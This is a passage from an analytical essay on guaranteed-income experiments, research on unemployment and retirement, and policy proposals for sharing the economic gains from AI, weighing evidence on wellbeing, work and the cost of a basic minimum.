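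Stress followed the same pattern. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, a second paper on the trial, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that stress fell by almost 0.1 SD in the first year and then returned to the control group's level. Food security also improved a lot at first, but by the end, people who received $1,000 a month reported no better ability to meet their food needs than people who received $50. This is a problem for proposals to meet basic needs with cash, since food is one of the most basic needs.

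Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut back by about as much. The share of recipients in work fell by 3.9 percentage points. Households earned about 29 cents less for each dollar they received. Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure. They didn't sleep longer or better, and Miller and colleagues could rule out even very small improvements. Vivalt and colleagues also found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, although the money should have made it easier to wait for a good one.

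| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients / controls | 107 / 1,580 | 1,000 / 2,000 |
| Monthly payment | €1,200 (controls: none) | $1,000 (controls: $50) |
| Household at the start | One person | Three people on average |
| In paid work at the start | 94% | 58% |
| Wellbeing | Up 0.38 SD, and lasting | Up in year one, then no difference |
| Paid work | No fewer people in work, slightly shorter hours | 3.9 points fewer in work, 1–2 hours a week less |
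| Money saved | More than a third | Almost none |
| Sleep | Up to 20 minutes a night longer | No change |

### Explanations for the difference

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the German and American results, even though there were only 107 German recipients. The German data are compatible with effects between roughly 0.23 and 0.53 SD, while the American data rule out an overall gain of more than about 0.03 SD. The two teams used different indexes, but that is very unlikely to account for such a large gap.

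Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is that each German recipient lived alone and controlled the whole payment. American households had three members on average, so their 1,000 dollars had to support more people. Compared with the control group, they received 950 dollars a month more and earned about 275 dollars less, which left 675 dollars, or 225 per person. Dividing by three exaggerates the difference, because people who live together share a kitchen and the rent. Statisticians often adjust for this by dividing by the square root of household size, which gives about 390 dollars. The German payment was still around three times that.

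Members of a household may also disagree about how to use the money. Bohmann and colleagues cite a study in Uganda in which cash didn't improve teenage girls' mental health when they had to spend it on their families' essential needs. This would support the baseline view's emphasis on autonomy and be another reason to pay individuals instead of households.

Household size can explain why the gain was small, but not why it disappeared, because American households were just as large in the first year, when recipients did feel better. Miller and colleagues suggest that partners and relatives may have put more pressure on recipients to share as time went on. Checking whether the gain lasted among Americans who lived alone would test this, but Miller and colleagues compared adults by insurance, income, age, health, state and whether they had skipped medical care because of the cost, not by household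 size.

They did test something close to another of the German team's explanations, and the results didn't support it. Germany has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net, so perhaps Germans could spend the money on living better while Americans had to spend it on doctors and emergencies. At the start, 29 percent of the Americans had no health insurance. If this were the main explanation, people with unmet medical needs should have gained least in wellbeing. But those who had skipped care because of the cost were the only group with estimated improvements in mental and physical health, though these weren't statistically significant. Recipients as a whole spent only about 20 dollars a month more on medical care, so doctors' bills can't have used up much of the payment.

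Bohmann and colleagues also note that the Americans worked less, and a job provides structure and company as well as pay. This can't have changed average wellbeing much. In the time-use data from *The Measure Matters*, unemployed people rated their lives 0.37 SD lower than employed people. If 4 in 100 recipients stopped working and each lost that much, average wellbeing would fall by about 0.015 SD. People who left a job because they could afford to would presumably lose less.

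Savings seem more important. A German who put aside an extra 447 euros a month had about 16,000 euros more after three years, enough to replace the payment for 13 months. Bohmann and colleagues think the gain lasted because recipients had formed better habits, but it may have lasted partly because they still had the money. The Americans had hardly any savings, and their debts rose by 1,000 to 2,000 dollars relative to the control group. Some had taken on higher rents and loan payments, which could have brought the stress back. The Germans could save more easily, though, because nearly all of them had jobs and they already owned about 25,000 euros on average.

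The timing rules out or at least weakens some other explanations. The American gain had already faded in the second year, and the first scheduled reminder that the money would stop came a year before the end, so distress about losing the payments doesn't easily explain the fading. The pandemic overlapped with the first year of the American trial and may have made cash unusually welcome, but it also overlapped with the start of the German trial, where the gain persisted after the pandemic eased.

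### Adaptation, disappointment and a shrinking raise

Hedonic adaptation would explain the American pattern. Vivalt and colleagues say their results are consistent with it but don't claim to have shown it, and other things could produce the same curve. For example, recipients may have felt let down because they had expected the money to change their lives more than it did. Economists' forecasts, which Miller and colleagues collected before the final data, were also too optimistic about health on average.

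Recipients may also have misjudged particular decisions. Someone who moves to a better flat can find that the heating costs more than she budgeted for, and someone who finally buys a car can have it broken into. A man might leave a job he dislikes, confident of finding another within six months, and still be looking a year later.

Another possible explanation, less psychological, is that the payment shrank relative to household income. At the start, 1,000 dollars a month equalled about 40 percent of household income. But many participants were young or temporarily poor, and incomes rose in both groups. Control households averaged about 48,200 dollars a year over the trial, so the payment was worth only about a quarter of what a household would have had without it.

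The American result is less surprising when the income gain is measured in doublings. After subtracting lost earnings, the average recipient's household had about $56,900 a year, compared with about $48,800 for a control household, a gain of 0.22 doublings. Clancy's comparison between countries found half a point of life satisfaction per doubling, which would predict a rise of 0.11 points. The trial narrowly rules that out. Albinsky's figure from other cash trials, 0.2 points per doubling, would predict a rise of only 0.04, which could easily have gone undetected. The trial is therefore good evidence that a modest raise has no large lasting effect, but only weak evidence that income has no effect at all.

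The German trial, by contrast, found a larger effect than expected. For someone on the average income in that trial, an extra 1,200 euros was equivalent to 0.69 doublings of income. Boyce and colleagues found that life satisfaction in Britain rose by about 0.07 SD per doubling. At that rate, the German recipients' overall life satisfaction would have risen by 0.05 SD, but it rose by 0.35 SD, seven times as much. That gain also exceeds the average effects of cash in poorer countries, which are 0.07 SD for mental health and 0.13 SD for life satisfaction according to a review cited by Bohmann and colleagues.

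A guaranteed payment may do more for people than the same sum in wages because nobody can take it away for three years. Or the German figure may be too high. The recipients had won a place that two million people wanted, from a charity whose cause about half of them strongly supported, and gratitude could have led them to overstate their wellbeing. Bohmann and colleagues reply that recipients ended up no more supportive of basic income than the control group, and that what people said about their working hours matched official records. But people can report their hours accurately and still overstate how good they feel. The team had hoped to measure a stress hormone in hair samples, which would have helped to check for this, but too few people provided samples.

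The German control group could also have been disappointed. The Americans had signed up for "$50 or more" a month and all received at least that, while the German controls had hoped for 1,200 euros and got nothing. Disappointment probably explains little of the gain in mental health, since recipients' scores rose by 0.32 SD and the controls' scores stayed the same. It could explain more of the gain in purpose. A national survey showed no general trend in Germany that could have hidden a larger effect of disappointment.

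The German trial probably shows a real and fairly lasting gain, though a repeat with more people might well find a smaller gain. The individual payment, its size and the recipients' savings all seem to have helped, but no trial has yet varied these one at a time.

### Other trials and one-off payments

A newer American trial is more encouraging but much harder to trust. In *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income*, Stanhope, Lewis and colleagues (2026) studied Black women in Georgia with a median income of $11,400 a year. After two years, recipients reported less distress and better sleep than women who had lost the lottery for places, though they didn't sleep significantly longer.

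However, only 41 percent of recipients and 12 percent of the control group took part in the survey after one year. The lottery made the two groups comparable at the start, but the women who answered may not have been. If those who answered in the control group were the ones struggling most, because they needed whatever the survey paid, the recipients would look healthier by comparison even if the money had done nothing for them. The bias could also run the other way if the women with the worst problems had no time for surveys.

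Other American programmes paid less. One in Compton, California, gave 695 mostly Hispanic households about 450 dollars a month for two years. Bohmann and colleagues count it among the trials that found no lasting improvement in mental health.

They put the single payments made by Jaroszewicz and colleagues in the same category. Between July 2020 and May 2021, that team gave 2,000 dollars to 699 Americans and 500 dollars to 1,374 others, and compared them with 3,170 who got nothing. The paper's title, *Cash Can Make Its Absence Felt*, suggests why a small sum might disappoint. Two thousand dollars can clear a debt, but it may also remind someone how much else they can't pay for. However, Dwyer and Dunn (2022) found that a windfall raised life satisfaction, so one-off payments aren't always too small to have an effect.

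Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) studied Swedes who had won much larger sums, 100,000 dollars or more, in lotteries. In the long run, each 100,000 dollars raised life satisfaction by 0.034 SD, and mental health didn't improve. The German recipients got 43,200 euros each, so at the Swedish rate their life satisfaction would have risen by less than 0.02 SD.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because a lottery winner may spread the money over decades. Over twenty years, 100,000 dollars comes to about 417 dollars a month, much less than the German payment. Bohmann and colleagues add that managing a lump sum can be stressful, while a monthly payment fits into an ordinary budget. They also argue that regular payments are harder to get used to, but the American trial counts against this, since its payments were just as regular. Some studies of other lotteries found better mental health among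 winners, one found that it may have got worse, and Kuhn's team in the Netherlands found no change in life satisfaction.

The Swedish result is evidence against the idea that great wealth would transform people's lives. It is weaker evidence against a guaranteed minimum, because most of the Swedish winners presumably had the basics already. If the baseline view is right, they should have gained only a little.

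### Paying some people and paying everyone

These studies all compare people who got money with people who didn't. Under a national guarantee, everyone would get it, and 107 recipients scattered across Germany are far too few to affect anyone else's rent or wages. The trials therefore can't show what happens when ranks and prices also change.

The average German recipient's income rose from about 1,945 to 3,145 euros a month, overtaking every income in between, so Plant's objection to cash trials applies here too. But the rise in rank probably doesn't account for most of the gain. In Boyce and colleagues' British data, even moving from the bottom of the income ranking to the top corresponded to only a 0.29 SD increase in life satisfaction. If recipients climbed a third of the way up, rank would account for about 0.10 SD of their 0.35 SD gain.

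Prices could matter more. Suppose a city has 1,000 flats and 1,100 households that want one. If one household gets an extra 1,200 euros a month, it can outbid the others. If all 1,100 get it, a hundred still go without, and landlords can charge more. If rents rose by 400 euros, a third of every tenant's payment would go to the landlord. American recipients were 4.1 percentage points more likely than the controls to move during the trial, but moving would be harder if everyone were bidding for the same flats. The share of a universal payment that people could keep would depend partly on how many homes builders could add.

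A government would also have to fund a national guaranteed income. Donors covered the German trial's cost of 4.6 million euros, and no recipient's taxes rose to pay for it. Giving 1,200 euros a month to each of Germany's roughly 70 million adults would cost about a trillion euros a year. If the government raised that through income tax, many people would pay about as much in extra tax as they received, so we could learn little from a trial about how much they would gain under the policy.

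Giving everyone the income could also have benefits that these trials couldn't show. A waiter who can afford to refuse a late shift is better off, but his employer can ask someone else. If every waiter could refuse, the restaurant might have to pay more or close earlier. Vivalt and colleagues' finding that jobs got no better doesn't rule this out, because there were too few recipients to change what employers offered. People might also get more out of a free evening if their friends were free too. And nobody would apply for the payment, miss out and then see others receive it.

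A three-year trial also cannot show what people would do with an income for life. They might retrain, have a child sooner, work much less or get used to the money completely. In the American trial, the drop in work grew over time, until recipients began looking for jobs more actively in the final year, with the payments about to end. People with a permanent income would not have that reason to look for work.

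## How people fare when they do not have a paid job

Cash trials provide little evidence about life without paid work, because most recipients who had jobs kept them. But many people already live without a job or without needing one, and Chan and colleagues compared five such groups: unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, spouses who depend on a partner's income, and citizens of Gulf states with government jobs. In an American poll they cite, 67 percent of people said jobs are necessary for purpose and dignity. Retirees are the clearest counterexample, since most are satisfied with their lives. Unemployed people are less satisfied on average than people with jobs, even in countries that support the unemployed well.

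### What a job provides besides pay

Around 1930, the only large factory in Marienthal, an Austrian village, closed. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied what happened to the people who lost their jobs, and she later argued that work provides five things besides pay:

- Time structure: a job divides up the day, the week and the year.
- Social contact: workers regularly meet people outside their family.
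- Shared purpose: they feel useful to others and part of something larger than themselves.
- Status: other people, and society at large, respect them for having a job.
- Activity: a job sets goals that get people to do things.

Jahoda thought hobbies and volunteering could rarely replace everything a job provides besides income. Another psychologist, David Fryer, replied that losing income causes most of the harm of unemployment, because people who are short of money can't plan ahead or control their lives. If Fryer is right, a guaranteed income could prevent much of this harm, whereas Jahoda's view implies that people would still lack most of what they had lost.

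Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) combined 106 studies to test both ideas in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*. They estimated how strongly each benefit predicts mental health when the others are held equal, and how much less of each benefit unemployed and retired people have than employed people. Multiplying the two estimates gives a rough idea of how much each shortfall matters. All figures are in standard deviations (SD).

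| Benefit | Link with mental health | Shortfall, unemployed | Link × shortfall | Shortfall, retired | Link × shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.15 | No clear difference | – |
| Shared purpose | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Time structure | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.09 | No clear difference | – |
| Status (respect) | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Social contact | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
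| Activity | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Total | | | about 0.5 | | about 0.2 |

Money matters more to mental health than any other single benefit of work, as Fryer would expect, but Jahoda's five non-financial benefits together matter about twice as much. This suggests that a payment that made unemployed people as financially comfortable as employed people would close about a third of the gap in mental health. However, the estimate relies on correlations, and depression may itself make people feel useless and find their days shapeless.

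Retired people lack company and activity even more than unemployed people do, but these two have the weakest links with mental health. Retired people keep nearly all of their respect, and they aren't clearly worse off financially than employed people. This may be why they do well despite losing so much of the benefits of work that Jahoda listed.

Jahoda meant social contact with a range of people, which isn't the same as having close friends, so the weak link with social contact may be less of a problem for the baseline view than it seems. Chan and colleagues also report that unemployed people don't necessarily see less of their friends and family. They do give up clubs and expensive outings, largely because they can't afford them, and a guaranteed income could help with that.

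### Why unemployed people can have good days

*Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* quotes Jahoda's view that unemployed people "do not enjoy their 'leisure'". The time-use study by Knabe and colleagues suggests she was partly right. It found that employed and unemployed Germans had the same average mood. The unemployed felt worse during similar activities but had more free time. As a result, the employed felt better on Sundays, when few people work, but the difference almost disappeared on weekdays.

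Life satisfaction doesn't recover in the same way. Knabe and colleagues suggest that people get used to their new daily routine but still believe that a good life includes a job, so they fall short of their own standard when they are asked to judge their lives.

The finding about mood is less certain than the one about satisfaction. Only about 15 percent of the unemployed people the interviewers approached took part, and the most miserable may have been less willing to do so. Hoang and Knabe (2021), in *Replication*, reanalysed American data and found that unemployed people seemed sadder and in more pain than employed people. Their results depended heavily on how they defined unemployment and which measure of wellbeing they used.

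### Losing a job in a country with a strong safety net

Denmark's generous welfare system makes it a good place to check whether public support prevents the harm of losing a job. In *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, Browning and Heinesen (2011) compared 33,070 men who lost steady full-time jobs there when their workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002 with similar men whose workplaces weren't shrinking. When a whole workplace closes, workers lose their jobs whether or not they are ill or drink too much, so the comparison is fairly good evidence of what job loss itself causes.

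In the year of the closure, the men who lost their jobs were 84 percent more likely to die than the others. The difference was 36 percent over the first four years and 10 percent over the first twenty. Deaths from circulatory disease rose, as did suicides and suicide attempts, alcohol-related illness and serious traffic accidents. Cancer did not increase, which is consistent with job loss doing harm mainly through stress and drinking.

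These percentages are large partly because few men of working age die in any given year, so the absolute increase gives a better sense of scale. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, a Dutch study of older men, found that losing a job when a firm closed raised the chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 167 men.

A strong safety net doesn't remove the harm of losing a job. Money may still matter, because people who lose a job often earn less for years afterwards, and Browning and Heinesen count this among the possible causes of the harm. Better support also seems to help. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones. Different attitudes to work may explain part of that gap, but more generous unemployment benefits also reduced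 the effect of unemployment on suicide risk within the United States. No country has tested what happens when people lose their jobs but keep their full income permanently.

### Retirees, mothers and lottery winners

More than 90 percent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives, according to Chan and colleagues. In one study they cite, which followed people into retirement, wellbeing hardly changed for about 70 percent, dipped and then recovered for 25 percent, and improved for 5 percent, often after they left a job that made them unhappy. The study found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently, but it included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring.

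Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees feel they were forced to retire, for example because they fell ill or their employer let them go. These retirees have worse mental and physical health than those who retired willingly, even when researchers compare people with similar incomes and health. The comparisons may not remove all the effects of illness, since someone who retired because of a bad back may be less healthy than their answers to a health questionnaire suggest.

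A study of mothers supports the same conclusion, and illness is less likely to explain its results. Whether a mother's situation matched what she wanted mattered most. Mothers at home who wanted a job fared worst, even compared with those who worked because they needed the money and would rather have been at home. Together, these results are some of the best support for the baseline view's emphasis on autonomy, although unhappy people may wish for whatever they don't have.

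Retirement has drawbacks even for people who choose it. Comparisons of countries with different retirement rules suggest that stopping work early harms people's memory and thinking. Retirees' sense of purpose also tends to fall slightly, though it often rises among people who leave physically hard jobs that gave them little control. Volunteering seems to help older people with both problems, and studies find benefits from as little as an hour a week.

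Lottery winners can choose whether to work more freely than almost anyone, and in several American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 percent of them kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under 400,000 dollars, which wouldn't support a young person for life, but in one of the American studies it was 7.2 million. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or their job was rewarding. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others cut their hours.

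These choices suggest that most people want something from work besides pay, but not that they would be unhappy without a job. Someone who wins the lottery at forty may keep working partly because all her friends are at work during the day. Her job is also different once she can leave whenever she likes, even if the work is the same.

### Giving people work or just the money

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that separated the effects of a job from those of its pay. The participants were 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal jobs. One randomly chosen group worked about three days a week for two months, recording what their neighbours were doing, and earned an average of 450 taka (about 5 dollars) a week. A second group received the same sum for answering a five-minute weekly survey. A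 control group answered the survey for 50 taka.

The job improved an index of mental and social wellbeing by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash alone improved it by 0.06 units, which could easily be due to chance, even though 450 taka was enough to at least double a refugee's weekly consumption. Life satisfaction, however, rose significantly in both the job and cash groups.

At the end, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week of work. About 70 percent were willing to do it for nothing, and 55 percent still preferred unpaid work when the alternative was a short survey that paid 200 taka, roughly the average refugee's savings.

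The extra benefit of working went mainly to men. Men ranked themselves higher within their families when they had a job and lower when they got only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. Giving workers a schedule made no measurable difference, and neither did how idle they had been before. In this camp, the job seems to have helped more by making men feel valuable to their families than by keeping people busy.

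The job in the experiment was easy to like because it took about two and a half hours a day and nobody risked dismissal. Life without it was also unusually bleak, since most participants had symptoms of depression and few ways to spend their time. By contrast, a retired teacher in Vienna has a garden, a library card and a pension she feels she earned. The experiment is strong evidence that cash can't always replace work, but it provides little evidence about how often that is true in rich countries.

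In 2020 the public employment service began guaranteeing a job to every resident of the municipality around Marienthal who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. The jobs included carpentry, gardening and helping elderly neighbours. Participants had to attend training, but they could refuse the job and keep their benefits. Nobody who was offered a job after training refused it.

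After a few months, people who had started the job early scored 0.73 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 1, against 0.58 for those still waiting to start. They also scored 0.68 against 0.57 on a measure of the benefits of work, which included Jahoda's five benefits and freedom from financial strain. Depression, anxiety and people's sense of their social status didn't clearly change. But only 42 people answered the wellbeing questions. Those who started early also had 392 euros a month more, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the job from the effect of the pay.

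The Austrian programme does show that a voluntary job guarantee can attract people. Such a guarantee may also cost little more than unemployment benefits. INET Oxford, a research institute, estimated that a year of Austrian unemployment benefits cost about 30,000 euros per person and forecast 29,841 euros for the programme. In a later evaluation, Kasy and Lehner found that the employment service's spending temporarily rose by 28 percent, but participants' incomes rose by the same amount.

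### Depending on whoever pays

People who choose not to work can later lose their autonomy if they live on someone else's money, because the money may stop or they may have to obey that person to keep it. Chan and colleagues use marriage as an example. Women with their own income are more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave happy ones. After a divorce past age fifty, women's standard of living falls by 45 percent on average and men's by 21 percent, partly because many of the women had given up years of paid work to raise children.

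Governments can be providers of this kind too. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60 percent of their working citizens, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 percent. These jobs were secure, well paid and fairly light, and public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private-sector employees. Many young people preferred to stay unemployed until a government job came up. After oil prices crashed in 2014, governments that cut subsidies on necessities often responded to public objections with restrictions and repression.

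A guaranteed minimum could free a woman from depending on her husband, but it could also make them both dependent on the state, which is harder to leave than a marriage. In the economy Restrepo describes, people would also have little bargaining power, because a strike would hardly reduce output. By the baseline view's own standards, a guarantee that a government can withdraw at will is therefore worth less than its cash value. It feeds and houses people but leaves them with less control over their future than a wage earner who could find another employer has.

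### If most people stopped working

Some of the harm of unemployment comes from the belief that adults ought to have jobs. In a German study that Chan and colleagues describe, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and started to count as retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found 23 percent less depression among people without work once they passed the early retirement age.

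Retirement also ends job applications and the pressure to find work, so part of the improvement may come from greater autonomy, which an unconditional payment could provide at any age. But other evidence also suggests that the norm of working matters. Unemployment does more harm in countries where people believe more strongly in a duty to work, and in most studies it hurts men more than women. This counts against the part of the baseline view that plays down status, at least if status means respect, because unemployed people can mind what others think of them even when they have friends and free time.

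AI might weaken the norm of working by putting many people out of work at once. In Britain, unemployment harmed people's mental wellbeing less if their partner, or many people of the same sex in their region, were also out of work. If that pattern held as unemployment spread, the last people to lose their jobs would suffer less than the first. But if AI replaced translators and not plumbers, the translators would still live among people with jobs, so the norm might not weaken for them.

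Other cases suggest that the norm can survive mass unemployment. Only 11 percent of the refugees in Hussam and colleagues' sample had worked in the previous month, yet a small job improved how men saw their own standing. Most people in Marienthal lost their jobs around 1930, and Jahoda found them in despair even though so many of their neighbors were also out of work. In Denmark, losing a job raised the risk of death more where local unemployment was high. But all of these people had lost income or were very poor, and the refugees had grown up expecting to support their families. In these cases, it is hard to separate shame from poverty or from the fear of never finding another job.

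No one has yet studied a rich society in which most working-age adults stopped working and kept secure incomes, so no one can say how much of the harm of being without a job would remain. Retirement shows that a society can respect a large group of people who don't work. But many people think retirees earned their pensions through decades of work, and a generation that never had jobs would need to be respected for some other reason.

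## Would AI provide the minimum, and leave people time, company and control?

A generation that never had jobs would still need food, homes and doctors. AI could make some parts of the material minimum much cheaper, but that wouldn't ensure that everyone gets a share. AI could also affect the other things on the baseline view's list by changing how long people work, whom they talk to and who controls their income.

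### Which parts of the minimum get cheaper

AI should cut costs most where people mainly pay for knowledge. Once a company has trained a model, answering one more question about a rash, a tenancy agreement or a child's fractions homework costs almost nothing. Manufactured goods could also get cheaper if robots improve. Housing and personal care are harder to make cheaper. Robots may be able to build flats, but they can't add land near the city centre, and an old man who wants someone to sit with him needs that person's time.

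AI can meet several basic needs only in part. An AI tutor can explain fractions, but parents also rely on a school to look after a seven-year-old until three o'clock. AI can help find a drug, but the drug still has to get through trials and approval. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says this typically takes seven to eight years in the United States and Europe. He expects AI to overload the regulators unless they accept simulations in place of some tests. Electricity could become more expensive for a while, because data centres compete with households for it. Amodei thinks AI companies should cover any increase in bills, and says Anthropic has pledged to do so.

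This changes the cost of a guarantee. Suppose the minimum costs 20,000 dollars a year, half for things machines can supply and half for housing and personal care.

| | Machine-supplied half | Housing and care | Total | Housing and care as share of total | Average income | Minimum as share of average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 50% | $40,000 | 50% |
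| Machine-supplied goods become 90% cheaper | $1,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 | 91% | $40,000 | 27.5% |
| Housing and care also double in price, and incomes triple | $1,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | 95% | $120,000 | 17.5% |

In the last row, rents double because richer people bid more for the same homes, and care doubles in price because carers could earn more elsewhere. Economists call the second effect Baumol's cost disease. The minimum now costs slightly more than it did at the start, and almost all of it goes on housing and care. Society can afford it more easily, because it takes up 17.5 percent of the average income instead of half, but people whose own incomes haven't risen struggle to pay for it.

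Care might get cheaper instead if AI replaced so many office workers that they competed for jobs as carers, but only because carers would be badly paid. A guaranteed income would let carers refuse the worst-paid work, which would push the price of care back up.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, worry about the environment as well as the cost. They point out that when a factory becomes more efficient, people usually buy more of what it makes, so total use of materials can rise. They want economies to aim for enough for everyone and to cap resource use. They argue this partly on the grounds that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met, but the research on income doesn't clearly support that claim. A cap could also raise the price of energy for poor households unless the government gave them an allowance.

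### The Engels pause

Between 1760 and 1840, output per person rose in Britain while real wages grew little or not at all. The economic historian Robert Allen called this period the Engels pause, after Friedrich Engels. Profits grew before wages did. Crowding, coal smoke and poor sanitation in the cities kept life expectancy from improving much until the 1870s. The typical person born when the new machines arrived had stopped working before typical people gained anything. Stevenson sees the Engels pause as a warning about the early years of AI.

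Parliament responded with the Factory Act of 1833, which banned children under nine from factory work and limited older children's hours but didn't redistribute income. Modern governments already have taxes and benefits, so they could shorten such a pause. But even a ten-year pause would take up a quarter of many people's working lives.

Existing benefits wouldn't automatically keep up with an AI boom. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, worked through four scenarios for the US federal budget. In the mildest, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and everyone's income rises in proportion. After thirty years, output is 16 percent higher than it would otherwise be, and federal debt is lower by 39 percent of GDP. But 30 of those 39 points come from public spending that grows more slowly than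 the economy. For example, pensions already being paid rise with prices, not wages.

A benefit that follows average prices may not protect an absolute minimum. Suppose the average household in the example above spends three quarters of its money on things machines supply. If these become 90 percent cheaper while housing and care double in price, the household's cost of living falls by 42.5 percent. A payment of 20,000 dollars that followed this average would drop to 11,500, while the minimum would cost 21,000. The payment would have to follow the cost of the minimum itself, or the government could provide the housing directly.

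A rise of 16 percent over thirty years is tiny compared with what AI companies predict, but it could do a lot for poor people. If everyone's income rises by the same 16 percent, someone with a quarter of the average income gains 0.21 doublings, about as much as in the American cash trial, where the benefits faded. If everyone gets an equal share of the extra output, her income rises by 64 percent, or 0.71 doublings, about as much as in the German trial. In the harshest of the four scenarios, all the gains go to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population, so she would get nothing, and 6 percent fewer people have work.

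The gains may also end up in a different country from the people who lose their jobs. If an American company's chatbot replaced call centre workers in Manila, the workers would need the Philippine government to guarantee them a minimum, but it might not be able to tax the company's profits.

### Proposals for sharing the gains

Only some of the current proposals would guarantee anyone a minimum. The negative income tax that *Economic Policy for AGI* recommends comes closest. Under a simple version,

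payment = guarantee − withdrawal rate × earnings.

With a guarantee of 20,000 dollars and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent, someone with no earnings gets 20,000 from the government. Someone who earns 10,000 gets 15,000 from the government and has 25,000 in total, so working still raises their income. The payments stop when earnings reach 40,000. Whether this covers the minimum depends on how high the government sets the guarantee.

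AI agents evaluated the policies in the paper, so its ranking depends partly on their judgement. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas judge eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and agency, how well they would hold up in different scenarios, and how feasible they are. Agency is a welcome criterion because a policy can feed people and still leave them with no say. Jacobs and Imas wrote the essay for the DeepMind Institute, a forum that Google DeepMind launched in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, notes that the institute's essays give their authors' views, not Google's.

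OpenAI published its own list of proposals in April 2026. According to The Decoder, it includes a fund that would pay citizens directly from the growth AI brings, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and treating access to AI as a necessity like literacy or electricity. Fortune (2026) reports that it also includes higher taxes on the capital gains of the rich and possibly taxes on automated labour. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that the company also wants safety nets that expand automatically. That could matter a great deal to someone who loses her job, because Congress can take years to pass a law.

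In July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman proposed giving 5 percent of the company to a US wealth fund, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026). At the $850 billion valuation reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), that stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each of some 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4 percent a year, each person would get about $5 annually.

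Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the major AI companies, a holding worth about 7 trillion dollars. At the same rate, each American would get about 820 dollars a year, almost exactly what the Marshall Islands pays its citizens. If the companies became ten times as valuable, the payment would rise to about 8,200 dollars, less than half of a 20,000-dollar minimum. So a wealth fund could help pay for a guarantee, but taxes would have to pay for the rest.

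President Trump has also considered public stakes in AI companies, and his government already holds shares in Intel and IBM. Stan reported in June that there was no legal mechanism for giving Americans a share of firms like OpenAI. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, thinks AI companies are too unlike the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds for the same model to work. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A government that depended on their dividends would have a reason to regulate them lightly.

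Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside Amodei's essay, ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent, it suggests training grants, wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, and accounts that let people own shares in AI companies. At 10 percent, it adds larger unemployment benefits and "basic-needs relief". It mentions basic income only as a possibility if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels.

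The unemployment rate could be a poor trigger for aid because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the harshest scenario from Dynan and colleagues, unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points while another 4 percent of adults leave the labour force. If unemployment started at 4 percent, it would reach 6 percent, far below the level at which Anthropic proposes help with basic needs. But Anthropic also says that governments should watch labour force participation, wages and labour's share of income.

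| Proposal | What people would get | Would it guarantee a minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative income tax (*Economic Policy for AGI*) | Cash that shrinks as earnings rise | Yes, if the guarantee is high enough |
| Public wealth fund (OpenAI, Sanders) | A share of company profits | No, because the payment depends on profits |
| Help with basic needs at 10 percent unemployment (Anthropic) | Temporary relief | Only during a crisis |
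| Income replacement at unprecedented unemployment (Anthropic) | Perhaps a basic income or shares | Possibly |
| Wealth tax and basic income (O'Neill and colleagues) | Regular cash for everyone | Yes, if the payment is high enough |

Another approach is to insure workers against disruption from AI, as Litan (2026) proposes in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Insurance suits a call centre worker who needs a year to retrain, but it does less for a nineteen-year-old who can't find a first job.

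### Shorter hours or more work

AI may not give people more free time, at least at first. Stevenson gives the example of the twentieth-century home, where washing machines, vacuum cleaners and dishwashers took over much of the hardest work, but families came to expect cleaner floors, whiter shirts and more elaborate meals. If a machine washes a shirt in a quarter of the time but everyone changes shirts four times as often, people spend as much time on washing as before.

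In 1965, American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers together spend now. The hours eventually fell, but much of the time saved went into paid work. The share of women who were in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 percent by the end of the century.

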